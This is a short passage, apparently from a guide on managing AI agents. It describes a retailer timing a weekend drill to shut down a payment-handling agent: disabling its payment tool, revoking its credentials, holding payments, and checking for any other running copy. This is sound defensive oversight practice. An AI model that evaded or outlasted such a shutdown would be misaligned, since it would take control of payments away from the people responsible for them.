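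The retailer can rehearse a shutdown in about an hour. On a weekend, the manager asks whoever is on duty to stop the agent using only the written instructions. That person has to disable the payment tool, cancel the agent's credentials and hold any pending payments. A colleague records the time until the last payment leaves, then checks whether any other copy of the agent is still running and whether the clerks can open the waiting claims. The retailer can then use the measured time in its expected-loss calculation instead of a guess.
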